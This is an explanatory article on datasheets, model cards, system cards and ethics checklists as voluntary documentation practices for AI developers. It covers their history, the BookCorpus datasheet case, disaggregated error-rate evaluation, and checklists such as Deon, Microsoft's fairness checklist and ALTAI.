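# Datasheets, model cards and ethics checklists as voluntary practices for AI developers

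## What these documents are and what makes them voluntary

Datasheets, model cards and ethics checklists are documents in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) record what a dataset or model is, where it fails and which harms they considered. Researchers and companies proposed most of them between 2018 and 2020 as voluntary practices. Some publishers and governments have since required versions of them, but anyone can still publish a model online without documenting it.

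### What the reuser cannot see

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, sentences or rows of a table, that developers use to train or test a program. A trained model is the program that training produces, such as one that labels photographs, scores loan applicants or writes paragraphs. Developers often reuse both. Someone who downloads a dataset often gets very little information about how its makers chose the examples, whom they left out or which errors they already knew about. A model's weaknesses are even harder to discover, because nobody can simply read them off the numbers that make it up.

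*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) says that people who want to use a model in a particular setting cannot understand its systematic effects before they deploy it. It gives commercial face recognition as an example. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that such systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers showed only later how disproportionately computer vision systems erred on darker-skinned women.

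Specialists also miss known problems with datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, reviewed more than 500 articles on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether programs treat groups of people equitably. German Credit was the third most popular dataset in the field, and many researchers had used it to compare men with women. Grömping showed in 2019 that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from this data, but Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still made the comparison. They distinguish *opacity*, where a dataset is poorly documented, from *sparsity*, where the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. German Credit is a case of sparsity, so more documentation would not have solved the problem unless it appeared where people download the data.

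The makers of a dataset or model know more about it than the people who reuse it, but their knowledge is limited. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, concede that makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding bias often requires demographic information they lack, sometimes for good privacy reasons. This gap in makers' knowledge has grown for models, because developers now *fine-tune* published models (train them further for their own purposes) and publish the results for others to modify again. The makers of the parent model can hardly document these variants before they exist, and a variant can behave differently from the parent. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Uncertainties*, cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned variants were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content.

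### Who writes them and who reads them

A **datasheet** is a document in which the makers of a dataset answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and upkeep. It is mainly for people deciding whether to use the data, but Gebru and colleagues hoped that policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data the dataset contains would read it too. A **dataset card** is a shorter version on the dataset's page on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers publish datasets and models for others to download.

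A **model card** is a short document on a trained model's intended uses, test results, data and limits. Mitchell and colleagues intended it to be one to two pages long. Whoever releases the model writes the card. Its intended readers are other developers, organisations thinking of adopting the model, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The card's most distinctive part is *disaggregated evaluation*, in which the developer reports test results separately for each group or condition instead of giving one average.

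A **system card** is the long safety and capability report that a large AI company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 has results on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, child safety, political even-handedness and the model's behaviour when it operates a computer by itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements, health and deception of users. The model card of 2018 focused instead on differences between groups of people. Readers now also include outsiders who compare the cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns the companies' reports into trading cards, lets visitors compare models and look for gaps in the reporting.

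An **ethics checklist** is a list of questions or actions about possible harms that a team goes through at set stages of a project. Usually only the team reads the answers, and it can change its product as a result without publishing anything.

### Where they came from

The proposals borrowed their form from older industries. Electronics makers supply a datasheet with every component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and Gebru and colleagues took both the name and the idea from this practice. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) borrowed from food labels. Mitchell and colleagues drew on warning labels for food and toys. They also pointed to clinical trials, for which the US Food and Drug Administration in 1998 required results broken down by groups such as age, race and gender.

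The AI proposals borrowed the format of food labels and electronics datasheets but, at least at first, were voluntary. Congress, by contrast, made the food label compulsory in 1990, and electronics datasheets are backed by a large system of international standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission counts close to 20,000 experts working on those standards.

The proposals for these documents appeared within about a year of each other. Gebru and colleagues circulated a first draft of "Datasheets for Datasets" on 23 March 2018 and published a journal version in 2021. In May 2018, Holland and colleagues published the Dataset Nutrition Label, which consists of modules on a dataset's "ingredients", some of which software can fill in unaided. They had also run a survey in which 74% of respondents said their organisations had no explicit best practices for analysing data before building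 a model. The survey was small and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in private companies, so it is better evidence of the mood in which people wrote these proposals than of practice across the industry.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) covers datasets of speech and text. A data statement describes whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it, because a system trained on one population's language may fail on another's. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) covers the finished service rather than its parts, since a service may combine several models from several suppliers. It appeared in a journal in 2019. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented model cards at a conference in January 2019.

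Ethics checklists date from the same years as datasheets and model cards, but came from a slightly different group of people. Loukides, Mason and Patil argued for them in July 2018, inspired by surgical checklists. DrivenData produced one called Deon for data scientists, and a British government department wrote a *Data Ethics Workbook* for the public sector. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues noticed that hardly anyone had asked practitioners what they needed, and designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

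Some uptake came quickly. By January 2020, Gebru and colleagues had reported that academic researchers had released datasets with datasheets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting them internally. The team that built *The Pile* (2021), an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, chose to write both a datasheet and a data statement. It judged that practitioners used datasheets more often than the alternatives but cited only three examples, which suggests how thin the record was. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman later returned to the data statement in *Data Statements from Technical Concept to Community Practice*, expressly to get a community to use it, which publishing the idea had evidently not been enough to do.

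### The writer reflects, the reader chooses

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make dataset creators think harder about their work, by requiring them to answer questions about it, and to help people who reuse the dataset make better-informed choices.

A document can inform customers without making its developers reflect on their work, and the proposals disagree on which matters more. The disagreement is clearest over automation. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to write datasheets, since a maker who never answers the questions never reflects on them. Arnold and colleagues looked forward to automating nearly the entire FactSheet. Automation is a sensible way to inform customers, and probably more accurate than asking a tired engineer, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to make the engineer think.

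The benefits to writers and readers also differ in timing. Writers benefit only if they consider the questions before starting work, so Gebru and colleagues advise dataset makers to read all of them before collecting any data. Readers can benefit from a datasheet written much later. Fabris and colleagues wrote datasheets for German Credit and two other popular datasets decades after some of the data was collected. Those datasheets can help readers today, although they cannot change how the data was gathered. If a datasheet stays inside a company, its writers may have learned something from it, but people elsewhere who reuse the data get no benefit.

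The effect on the reader also depends on more steps than the proposals sometimes suggest. Bender and Friedman give an invented example in which a hospital in Abuja adopts an American system that detects disease outbreaks from Twitter posts. One component, made by another supplier, filters out posts that are not in English. It was trained on edited American and British text, so it discards most of what people in Abuja write, and the doctors end up ordering needless tests. A data statement for that component could plausibly have helped the hospital's staff spot the mismatch and ask for a replacement, but only if the supplier had written the statement, the American developers had passed it on, and somebody in Abuja had read it, understood what it implied for local English, and had enough authority to insist on a replacement.

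Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they did not expect standards to prevent misleading cards any time soon. Gebru and colleagues likewise did not intend datasheets to prove what a dataset contains.

### Degrees of compulsion

Documentation is *voluntary* when no law, employer, publisher or hosting site requires it for release. Several kinds of pressure fall between a free choice and a legal duty, and they differ in what a team risks by writing nothing.

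| Source of pressure | What a team risks by writing nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choice | Nothing beyond its own standards | The datasheet and data statement for *The Pile* |
| A hosting site's template | A visibly empty page | Hugging Face encourages structured model cards, as Tang and colleagues describe |
| An employer's rule | Trouble with management, perhaps a delayed launch | A company policy that requires safety tests before release |
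| A publisher's condition | Rejection of the paper | The conference rule that Bender and Friedman imagine |
| A law | Penalties from the state | The US food label since 1990 |

A template is still voluntary if the uploader can leave it blank, but people who would never have looked for its questions now see them. System cards are harder to classify. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, so the engineers who ran the tests were following rules, even where the company had set those rules for itself. A system card can therefore be voluntary for the company but required of its staff.

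Several of the people who proposed these documents saw voluntary use as temporary. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to start out voluntary because suppliers and customers still had to work out what belonged in them, and because early rules might hinder innovation. They expected customers to reward suppliers who provided FactSheets, and peer pressure to make them a de facto requirement, like the Energy Star label on appliances. They thought certification by outsiders might follow where the stakes were highest, as with children's toys, for which the maker's own declaration is not enough.

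Bender and Friedman proposed a gentler approach, in which conferences would first exempt data statements from page limits and only later require them. To show how a requirement could backfire, they imagined a future in which the main professional association in their field proposes in 2026 to make data statements compulsory, and a standard takes effect in 2028. Fewer papers from under-represented regions are then published, because reviewers reject them for missing or inadequate statements. Researchers also stop building new datasets, because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement. This thought experiment is not evidence that a requirement would have these effects, but it explains why they wanted data statements to be widely used voluntarily before any standard was set.

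### The claim under test

All of this assumes that voluntary use can become widespread. A common doubt is that only teams already inclined to take care will choose these practices. Madaio and colleagues come close to saying so for fairness work in general, which they found depended on "passionate individual advocates" and ad hoc processes. One product or program manager told them that under pressure "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". However, the practitioners had volunteered for a study of fairness, and the researchers recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. People who volunteer for such a study are likely to be advocates or to know some, so the interviews are better evidence of how advocates see their colleagues than of how many teams have no advocate.

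Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a data statement takes two to three hours once the information is available, which even an indifferent team could spare, but gathering the information can take much longer. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet may expose its makers to legal risk, which is presumably greatest for teams with something awkward to disclose. They expected makers to write datasheets only where the task fits their existing workflow.

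The claim that only careful teams document their work is worth testing in a weaker form, that most teams that document were already careful, since one careless team with a good model card would refute the literal version. The weaker claim would fail if enough indifferent teams documented anyway, because customers asked for it, as Arnold and colleagues predicted, or because a template made it easy. If the claim holds, this *self-selection* means that comparing documented datasets with undocumented ones cannot show what a datasheet does, because the two groups differed from the start.

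If the teams that volunteer to write these documents are mostly ones that would have thought about harms anyway, most of the intended effect on the writers would be lost, because a list of questions about harms adds little for them. Readers could still benefit somewhat, since even the most conscientious team knows things about its data that a stranger cannot find out without being told.

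## What a datasheet and a model card ask for

Gebru and colleagues spent about two years revising the datasheet's questions and ended up with more than fifty. They tried early versions on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, but answered more of them when they appeared among the ordinary questions about collecting and sharing data. After lawyers reviewed the draft, Gebru and colleagues stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked instead for facts that bear on compliance, so that dataset makers would not have to give a legal judgement.

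### Seven groups of questions

The seven groups roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table gives one question from each.

| Group | A question from it | Failure it can expose | When makers should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" | A funder's interest that readers cannot see | No set time, though they can answer at the outset |
| Composition | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Less data, or worse data, than reusers believe they have | After collection, having read the question before it |
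| Collection | "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" | Data taken without people's knowledge | After collection, having read the question before it |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" | Processing that removed something another task needs | After processing, having read the question before it |
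| Uses | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Unsuitable or harmful reuse | No set time |
| Distribution | "Will the dataset be distributed under a copyright or other intellectual property (IP) license"? | Makers sharing what they have no right to share | Before sharing the data, even inside their own organisation |
| Maintenance | "Is there an erratum?" | Known errors that never reach users | Before sharing the data |

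Timing matters most for the questions about collection, because a team that reads the consent question before gathering data can still ask people for permission. Less obviously, preprocessing can remove information that a later user needs. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text stored as a "bag of words", which counts each word but discards the order. Such data is useless for any task that depends on word order, so a reuser needs to know whether the original text still exists.

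Dataset makers may skip questions that do not apply, and Gebru and colleagues would rather have an incomplete datasheet than none. They wrote one for a collection of film reviews that other researchers had made, and had to mark several answers as unknown.

### The case of BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of free books from Smashwords, a self-publishing website for ebooks. Zhu, Kiros and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gathered it for a 2015 paper and published a short description and six summary statistics. Google later used BookCorpus to train BERT, a language model it came to use on almost every English search, and OpenAI used the collection for its early GPT models. In 2021 Bandy and Vincent, in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*, worked through a whole datasheet for BookCorpus as outsiders.

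The purpose given in the motivation section of BookCorpus's datasheet fits poorly with the dataset's later use in training language models. BookCorpus's makers wanted to match film dialogue to sentences in the corresponding books, as a step towards programs that describe what they see. They had no particular reason to make the collection representative of written English.

In answering the question about redundancies, Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 different books, although the makers had reported 11,038. Of these, 2,930 appeared more than once, and six appeared five times. According to a proposed edit to the dataset's card on Hugging Face, the copies were identical for all but five of the repeated books, and two of those five had slightly different versions in two genre folders. This suggests that the makers' software saved a book again for each genre that listed it. Bandy and Vincent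 also found 98 empty files and 655 books of under 20,000 words, although the makers had meant to include only longer ones.

Romance was the largest genre the makers listed, with 2,865 books, about 26% of their total. Bandy and Vincent found it heavily over-represented compared with BookCorpusOpen, a newer collection from the same website. They accept that there is no natural mix of genres to measure skew against. But they worry that many of these novels are sexually explicit, which adults who buy them expect but people using a language model trained on them may not.

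The makers of BookCorpus neither notified the books' authors nor asked for their consent. Bandy and Vincent found 111 copies of a sentence stating that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes". They conclude that, on a plain reading, sharing BookCorpus broke the copyright terms of many books. They leave the legal question to copyright experts, since American courts have sometimes treated comparable copying as fair use. Some authors had also begun to charge for their books. Of the 2,680 books Bandy and Vincent could match to current listings, 323 now cost money, $930.18 in total.

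Nobody outside the original team could establish who had collected the books and over what period, or whether the raw files still existed. The makers had withdrawn the public copy of the dataset. Bandy and Vincent obtained theirs through a security flaw in the makers' website, which they reported. They could not confirm that it was the version used to train BERT, although it matched many of the published figures.

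### Why the problems went unnoticed

Some of these facts were already public. The makers had reported in their own paper how many romance novels the dataset contained, and The Next Web's *Google’s AI has read enough romance novels to write one* (2016) repeated the number as a curiosity. The dispute over consent was also public. AWP's *Should Google Ask Authors Before Using Their Books for AI Research?* (2016) relayed a *Guardian* report that authors had not authorised the use. Bustle quoted the head of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, who called it a "blatantly commercial use of expressive authorship". Genre and consent were cases of what Fabris and colleagues call sparsity, because the facts were in newspapers and a computer vision paper, where someone training a language model had little reason to look.

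The duplicates were an example of opacity. Researchers kept citing the figure of 11,038, and the repeats may not have harmed the original task of matching films to books. Checking also became harder because the download link had stopped working by September 2016, as AWP noted. The copies shared file names and were easy to find, so the most plausible explanation is that it was nobody's job to look until two researchers had to answer a question about redundancies.

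BookCorpus is good evidence that datasheet questions can expose serious faults when the people answering want to find them, but much weaker evidence of how its makers would have answered. They gathered the books before datasheets existed, and a busy team could honestly have answered the question about redundancies with "none that we know of".

### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the model card with a program that detects smiles in photographs. They trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

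The first section, *model details*, gives the model's developer, date, version, type and licence, and a contact for questions. *Intended use* covers the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the uses they advise against. The smile detector was meant for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and for describing pictures to blind people. It was not meant for detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what a face looked like.

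*Factors* are conditions that may change how well the model works. They include groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. Developers list the factors they think relevant and, separately, those they tested, and explain any difference. For the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant. They tested only gender and age, because no public smile dataset had labels for the rest. The paper opens with face recognition's failures on darker-skinned women, but its own example has no results by skin type. The format makes this gap obvious, and Mitchell and colleagues repeat it under the card's caveats, but buyers who need results by skin type still don't have them.

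*Metrics* covers the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and any decision threshold, which in a smile detector is the score above which the program reports a smile. *Evaluation data* and *training data* describe the datasets used for testing and training. Developers who cannot reveal their training data may instead give basic facts about it, such as how groups are distributed in it. *Quantitative analyses* contains the test results, broken down by factor.

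In *ethical considerations*, developers discuss sensitive data, risks to life or safety, possible harms and what they did about them. How useful this section is depends heavily on the developers' effort. For the smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues wrote only that the photographs show public figures and that they inferred no new information about these people. *Caveats and recommendations* covers anything else, such as groups missing from the test data. Here Mitchell and colleagues admitted that CelebA's labels allowed only two genders.

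### Disaggregated evaluation

The seventh section is where a model card can reveal something that a single accuracy score conceals. Take an invented example. A developer tests a model on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and it errs on 3% of group A and 25% of group B. If e(g) is the number of errors in group g and n(g) the number of people in it, the group's error rate is

r(g) = e(g) / n(g)

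and the overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by their size:

r = (900 × 3% + 100 × 25%) / 1,000 = (27 + 25) / 1,000 = 5.2%

A buyer who sees only the overall error rate of 5.2% can't tell that the model is wrong for a quarter of group B, because a small group's errors have little effect on the average.

A program that sorts cases into "yes" and "no" can wrongly answer "yes" or wrongly answer "no", so Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four rates for each group. In the formulas, true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are correct "yes" and "no" answers, while false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are incorrect ones.

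| Rate | Formula | Meaning for a smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling faces that it labels as smiling |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling faces that it misses |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

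Mitchell and colleagues point out that people running a surveillance system may care most about false negatives, where the system misses someone, while the people under surveillance care about false alarms. Some definitions of fairness require a particular rate to be equal across groups. *Equality of opportunity*, for instance, requires equal false negative rates.

Across everyone in the test, the smile detector's four rates all fell between 4% and 14%, but it did worse on some groups. Its false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, meaning that a larger share of the older men it labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so it missed more of their real smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might be a poor choice for a diverse audience, and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

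The finding about older men concerns an *intersection*, a group defined by two characteristics at once. Its error rate has the same form,

r(g, h) = e(g, h) / n(g, h)

where n(g, h) counts only the people who belong to both g and h. Intersections can hide problems that even a careful breakdown misses. Suppose, in another invented example, that a developer tests 250 younger men, 250 older men, 250 younger women and 250 older women. The model errs on 2% of younger men and older women, but on 10% of older men and younger women. Men, women, younger people and older people then all have an error rate of exactly 6%. Tables by gender and by age would both suggest a perfectly even-handed model.

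Mitchell and colleagues take the idea from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. She discussed a discrimination lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and others brought against General Motors in 1976 and lost. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired in the factories were men.

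Intersectional groups quickly become small, which makes their error rates hard to estimate. If a model makes 25 errors among 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 18% to 34%. Five errors among 20 people give the same rate of 25%, but the interval widens to roughly 11% to 47%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) says that evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into a category such as "other". The paper offers a statistical model that produces more accurate estimates, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations, but a developer still needs group labels to use it.

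People other than those pictured assigned CelebA's gender and age labels by looking at the photographs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people choose for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. They also concede that it isn't always clear whether a dataset should include such labels. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) argue that design choices can change both an evaluation's results and its effects on people, including those whose data it uses. They also want developers to document those choices. Without that documentation, two model cards with similar tables may not be comparable.

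### What the two formats leave out

Neither format includes a check that the answers are true, as both sets of authors acknowledged. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test on public datasets so that outsiders could repeat the tests, and they recommended independent audits alongside the cards. But their second example covers a program from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, and its training data is proprietary, so readers cannot check the card's description of it.

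Model cards and datasheets also set no minimum standard for release. A developer could report the 25% error rate for group B, complete every other section and release the model anyway, and the card would still be a good one. Mitchell and colleagues assume that a careful review has already found the likely benefits to outweigh the risks before anyone publishes a card, but the format includes neither such a review nor rules for conducting one. Likewise, "No" is a complete answer to the datasheet question about consent, and BookCorpus still has the same copyright problems even though it is now well documented.

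Neither format obliges anyone to keep it current. Gebru and colleagues advise makers to issue an updated datasheet with each new version of a dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release of a model. The toxicity card compares the program's first and fifth versions on artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term they contain. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth did much better, so the first version's results would badly mislead someone using the fifth. Some users had discovered the problem before the card existed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that producing cards routinely might help teams catch such biases sooner, which is plausible, but this card described a fault that the developers had already worked to correct.

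Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, notes that neither datasheets nor model cards have a section on security. Appel proposes adding a tenth section to model cards, covering the risk of attack, the defences in place and the results of security tests. Appel also proposes extra datasheet questions, including one about known successful attacks on the dataset, but acknowledges that attackers can read the documentation too.

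Many developers leave the harder sections blank, and even a complete document can be unclear. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examined ten model cards and ten datasheets for information that engineers could use when building a larger system, such as a model's purpose, capabilities and limits. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets contained such information. But the documents often repeated themselves, and they mixed vague generalities with fine technical detail. The researchers had looked for high-quality examples among papers that cite the original proposals, so the average card is probably worse.

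### When a model has no particular use

The smile detector suits a model card unusually well because it does one thing and is either right or wrong about each photograph. Many of the card's questions are harder to answer for a general-purpose language model, which can draft a letter, write software or discuss an illness.

The section on intended use is the first to become less useful. Mitchell and colleagues let developers describe uses as broadly as they like, so "general text generation" is acceptable, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to adopt the model. The list of unsuitable uses also has no natural end, and can easily become a list of what the company forbids rather than what the model does badly.

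Measuring an error rate requires a right answer, and there isn't one when a chatbot writes a letter. The developer has to choose a task and a way of marking it first, and a good result on one task may reveal little about the next. It is also less clear which groups' error rates to compare. In the toxicity example, the groups are those that the comments mention. For a chatbot, they could equally be its users, whose dialects or languages it may handle unevenly. In the card for its language model Llama 2, Meta acknowledges testing it only in English. That card has 30 sentences in the sample that Peng and colleagues analysed, compared with 32 in the card for a program that traces blood vessels in brain scans.

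The datasheet has a similar problem with very large training sets. Gebru and colleagues count any text written by people as data that relates to people, so a company that trains on much of the web faces the questions about notice, consent and withdrawal for every writer. Almost none of these companies asked the writers for consent, so their answers do not help a reader choose between datasets. Gebru and colleagues foresaw part of this problem, conceding that people who assemble data from websites may be unable to ask for consent or learn who the writers are. They suggested giving overall figures for the population where these exist and, for data that changes constantly, documenting the number of items per second instead of a total.

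Datasheets also take a lot of work. BookCorpus contains just under a billion words, which is small by later standards, but Bandy and Vincent still had to judge its offensive content from a sample. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets for only three of the 200 or so datasets they surveyed. They gave the rest a much shorter "data brief" because they lacked the resources to write full datasheets for all of them. They also cite a warning by Bender and colleagues that some training sets are too large for anyone to document after the fact.

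Developers can still answer the simpler questions, such as who made a model, which version it is, what licence applies and which tests it was given. Some of these answers fit a fixed format that software can read. Rough counts of training data can also be informative. Bandy and Vincent cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of web text, contained more text from Google's patent website than from the English Wikipedia.

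## What an ethics checklist asks for and how a team uses it

An ethics checklist can go further than a datasheet or a model card and prompt a team to ask whether to build a system at all. Checklists for AI projects combine two kinds of item, which come from different industries and serve different purposes.

### Memory aids and conversation prompts

In aviation and medicine, a checklist is mostly a *memory aid*. Skilled people already know and agree on the steps, and the list keeps them from forgetting one when they are tired or in a hurry. Structural engineers use some checklists as *conversation prompts*. A tick means that the right people have met and discussed what could go wrong, including risks that nobody could have listed beforehand.

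Madaio and colleagues argue that AI ethics has more in common with structural engineering. People disagree about what fairness means, there is often no agreed technical step for ensuring it, and a single engineer rarely has the authority to decide. A yes-or-no question about whether a company has a risk assessment process oversimplifies the problem.

The case for using checklist items as conversation prompts is fairly convincing, but it doesn't apply to every item. A team either can or can't switch off a faulty model, for example, and an engineer can simply forget to set up a way to do it. There is also less evidence that conversation prompts work. Researchers have studied pilots' and surgeons' checklists extensively, but Madaio and colleagues found little research on structural engineers' checklists, which are meant to prompt conversation, and most of that research was limited to simulations.

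Even checklists used as memory aids can fail. After several airline crashes in the 1980s in which crews misused checklists, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items they thought other checks already covered, or ran several items together, and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended fitting each list to the airline's procedures and culture and specifying how crews should go through it, for instance by having the co-pilot read each item and the pilot confirm it.

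### Three checklists

Deon is a small program that adds an ethics checklist to a data science project. A data scientist types one command, and Deon writes the checklist to a file called ETHICS.md in the project's folder. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists*, the program's home page, recommends doing this as the first step of a project. Deon existed by October 2018, when Boing Boing's *Customizable ethics checklists for Big Data researchers* covered it.

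The default list has 21 items on data collection, storage, analysis, modelling and deployment. One reads "Have we tested model results for fairness with respect to different affected groups", which amounts to the disaggregated evaluation in a model card. Others cover informed consent, a plan for deleting data, and a way to switch off the model. DrivenData presents the items as prompts for discussion, but several are simply reminders. It says the main benefit of a checklist is making sure that important work isn't overlooked.

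Anyone who proposes a new default item must cite a published case in which neglecting the principle led to concrete harm. This rule keeps speculation off the default list, but it also excludes new kinds of harm until someone has been hurt and the case has been published. Teams can add their own items without waiting for such a case.

Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, by Madaio and colleagues, covers only fairness, but in much more detail. It divides a product's life into six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. For each stage, it suggests meetings where a team could discuss the items, such as the one that approves a new product or the review before launch.

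At the envision stage, the team considers "whether the system should exist", who would gain power from it, and whether the people it affects would rather do without it. At the define stage, the team chooses its own fairness criteria and decides how far the system may deviate from them. It then tests a prototype against these criteria and documents the data and models. The checklist suggests datasheets and model cards for this documentation. Even if the prototype passes, the team should test it with users from different groups, because the criteria may not cover every harm. After launch, the team watches for unexpected groups of users and revisits the earlier items as social norms change.

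The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) comes from a group of 52 experts convened by the European Commission in 2018. The group published a prototype with its ethics guidelines in 2019. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) says that over 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot before the group presented the final list on 17 July 2020. According to the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the pilot led the experts to shorten the list, use fewer vague adjectives and separate legal obligations from recommendations.

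ALTAI groups its questions under seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Many begin with "Did you", so they read like reminders. One is whether the organisation defined risk levels for each use of the system, and another is whether it tested for specific groups or problematic uses. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends answering them in a mixed team, with designers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. A web version turns the answers into a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets each requirement.

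| Checklist | Who signs it | What follows a "no" | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deon | Nobody | DrivenData expects the team to discuss the problem but prescribes no action | Anyone with access to the project's files, which means everyone if the project is public |
| Microsoft's list | Nobody, though the team should report sensitive uses to company leaders | The team revises the system or, if it cannot, records why, plans for the consequences and considers stopping | People inside the company, though outsiders may see a datasheet or model card that results |
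| ALTAI | Nobody | The web version may recommend improvements | Only the organisation, unless it chooses to share them |

A team can answer "no" to every question on any of the three checklists and still release its product. Microsoft's list comes closest to preventing a release, because the team has to write down why it is going ahead despite a known harm. That record could embarrass the company later, which gives the team a good reason to fix the problem but also a reason to describe it vaguely. ALTAI's confidentiality probably makes candid answers easier, but it also means customers cannot check them.

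### What practitioners wanted from the Microsoft list

Madaio and colleagues, working at Microsoft Research, began with 14 video interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. They asked practitioners how their teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist, and showed them a surgical checklist but no AI checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a list from existing checklists and research.

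In eight workshops, 19 practitioners then stuck notes on the draft to suggest changes and used coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the list and took it to 21 people in 19 further workshops, with storyboards showing teams using such a list well or badly. Afterwards they revised it again.

The fairness work these practitioners described depended on luck as well as on individual advocates. Teams found some problems only because engineers sat near each other or met in a hallway. Teams had no set time for raising concerns, so anyone who raised one held up colleagues who were under pressure to ship. One participant felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel", and others feared for their careers. Another recalled senior employees telling a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about the consequences, advice that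 is harder for junior staff to follow.

Participants wanted a checklist that fitted the meetings they already held, so the researchers arranged it by stage of development, whereas many other lists are arranged by ethical principle. Some items still fitted badly. Most participants expected to struggle to consult the people a system affects, because they lacked resources or good methods. Teams that tracked revenue and speed after launch typically had no process for tracking fairness. The researchers kept both items in the hope of pushing companies to change, which is defensible, but busy teams are probably most likely to skip these items. Participants from startups had no formal development process for a checklist to fit into.

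Many participants also thought that a list would achieve little without management's backing. One called the effect "magic" when a chief technology officer tells staff to think about ethics. This participant could write and publicise questions, but only leaders could get a thousand people to use them. Another imagined a vice president reviewing red, yellow and green fairness ratings for every product manager each quarter. Such ratings would get managers' attention, but other participants worried that teams would game any target.

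These findings describe what practitioners hoped a checklist would do. The researchers left pilot studies with real teams for later. Only trials, like those of surgical checklists, can show whether a checklist changes what people do.

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed up in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by examining how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt the list to their own products. Adapting it could help a team agree on what it meant by fairness, but it took negotiation and coordination that colleagues and employers undervalued. Changing Deon's list also requires some skill with programmers' tools. Reusing an adapted document is risky too. The researchers cite a team that reused one dataset's documentation template for another that seemed similar, leaving out sections that turned out to matter. If nobody gets credit for adapting a checklist properly,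 the task will tend to fall to the advocates already doing the rest of the fairness work.

### Box-ticking and the standing to object

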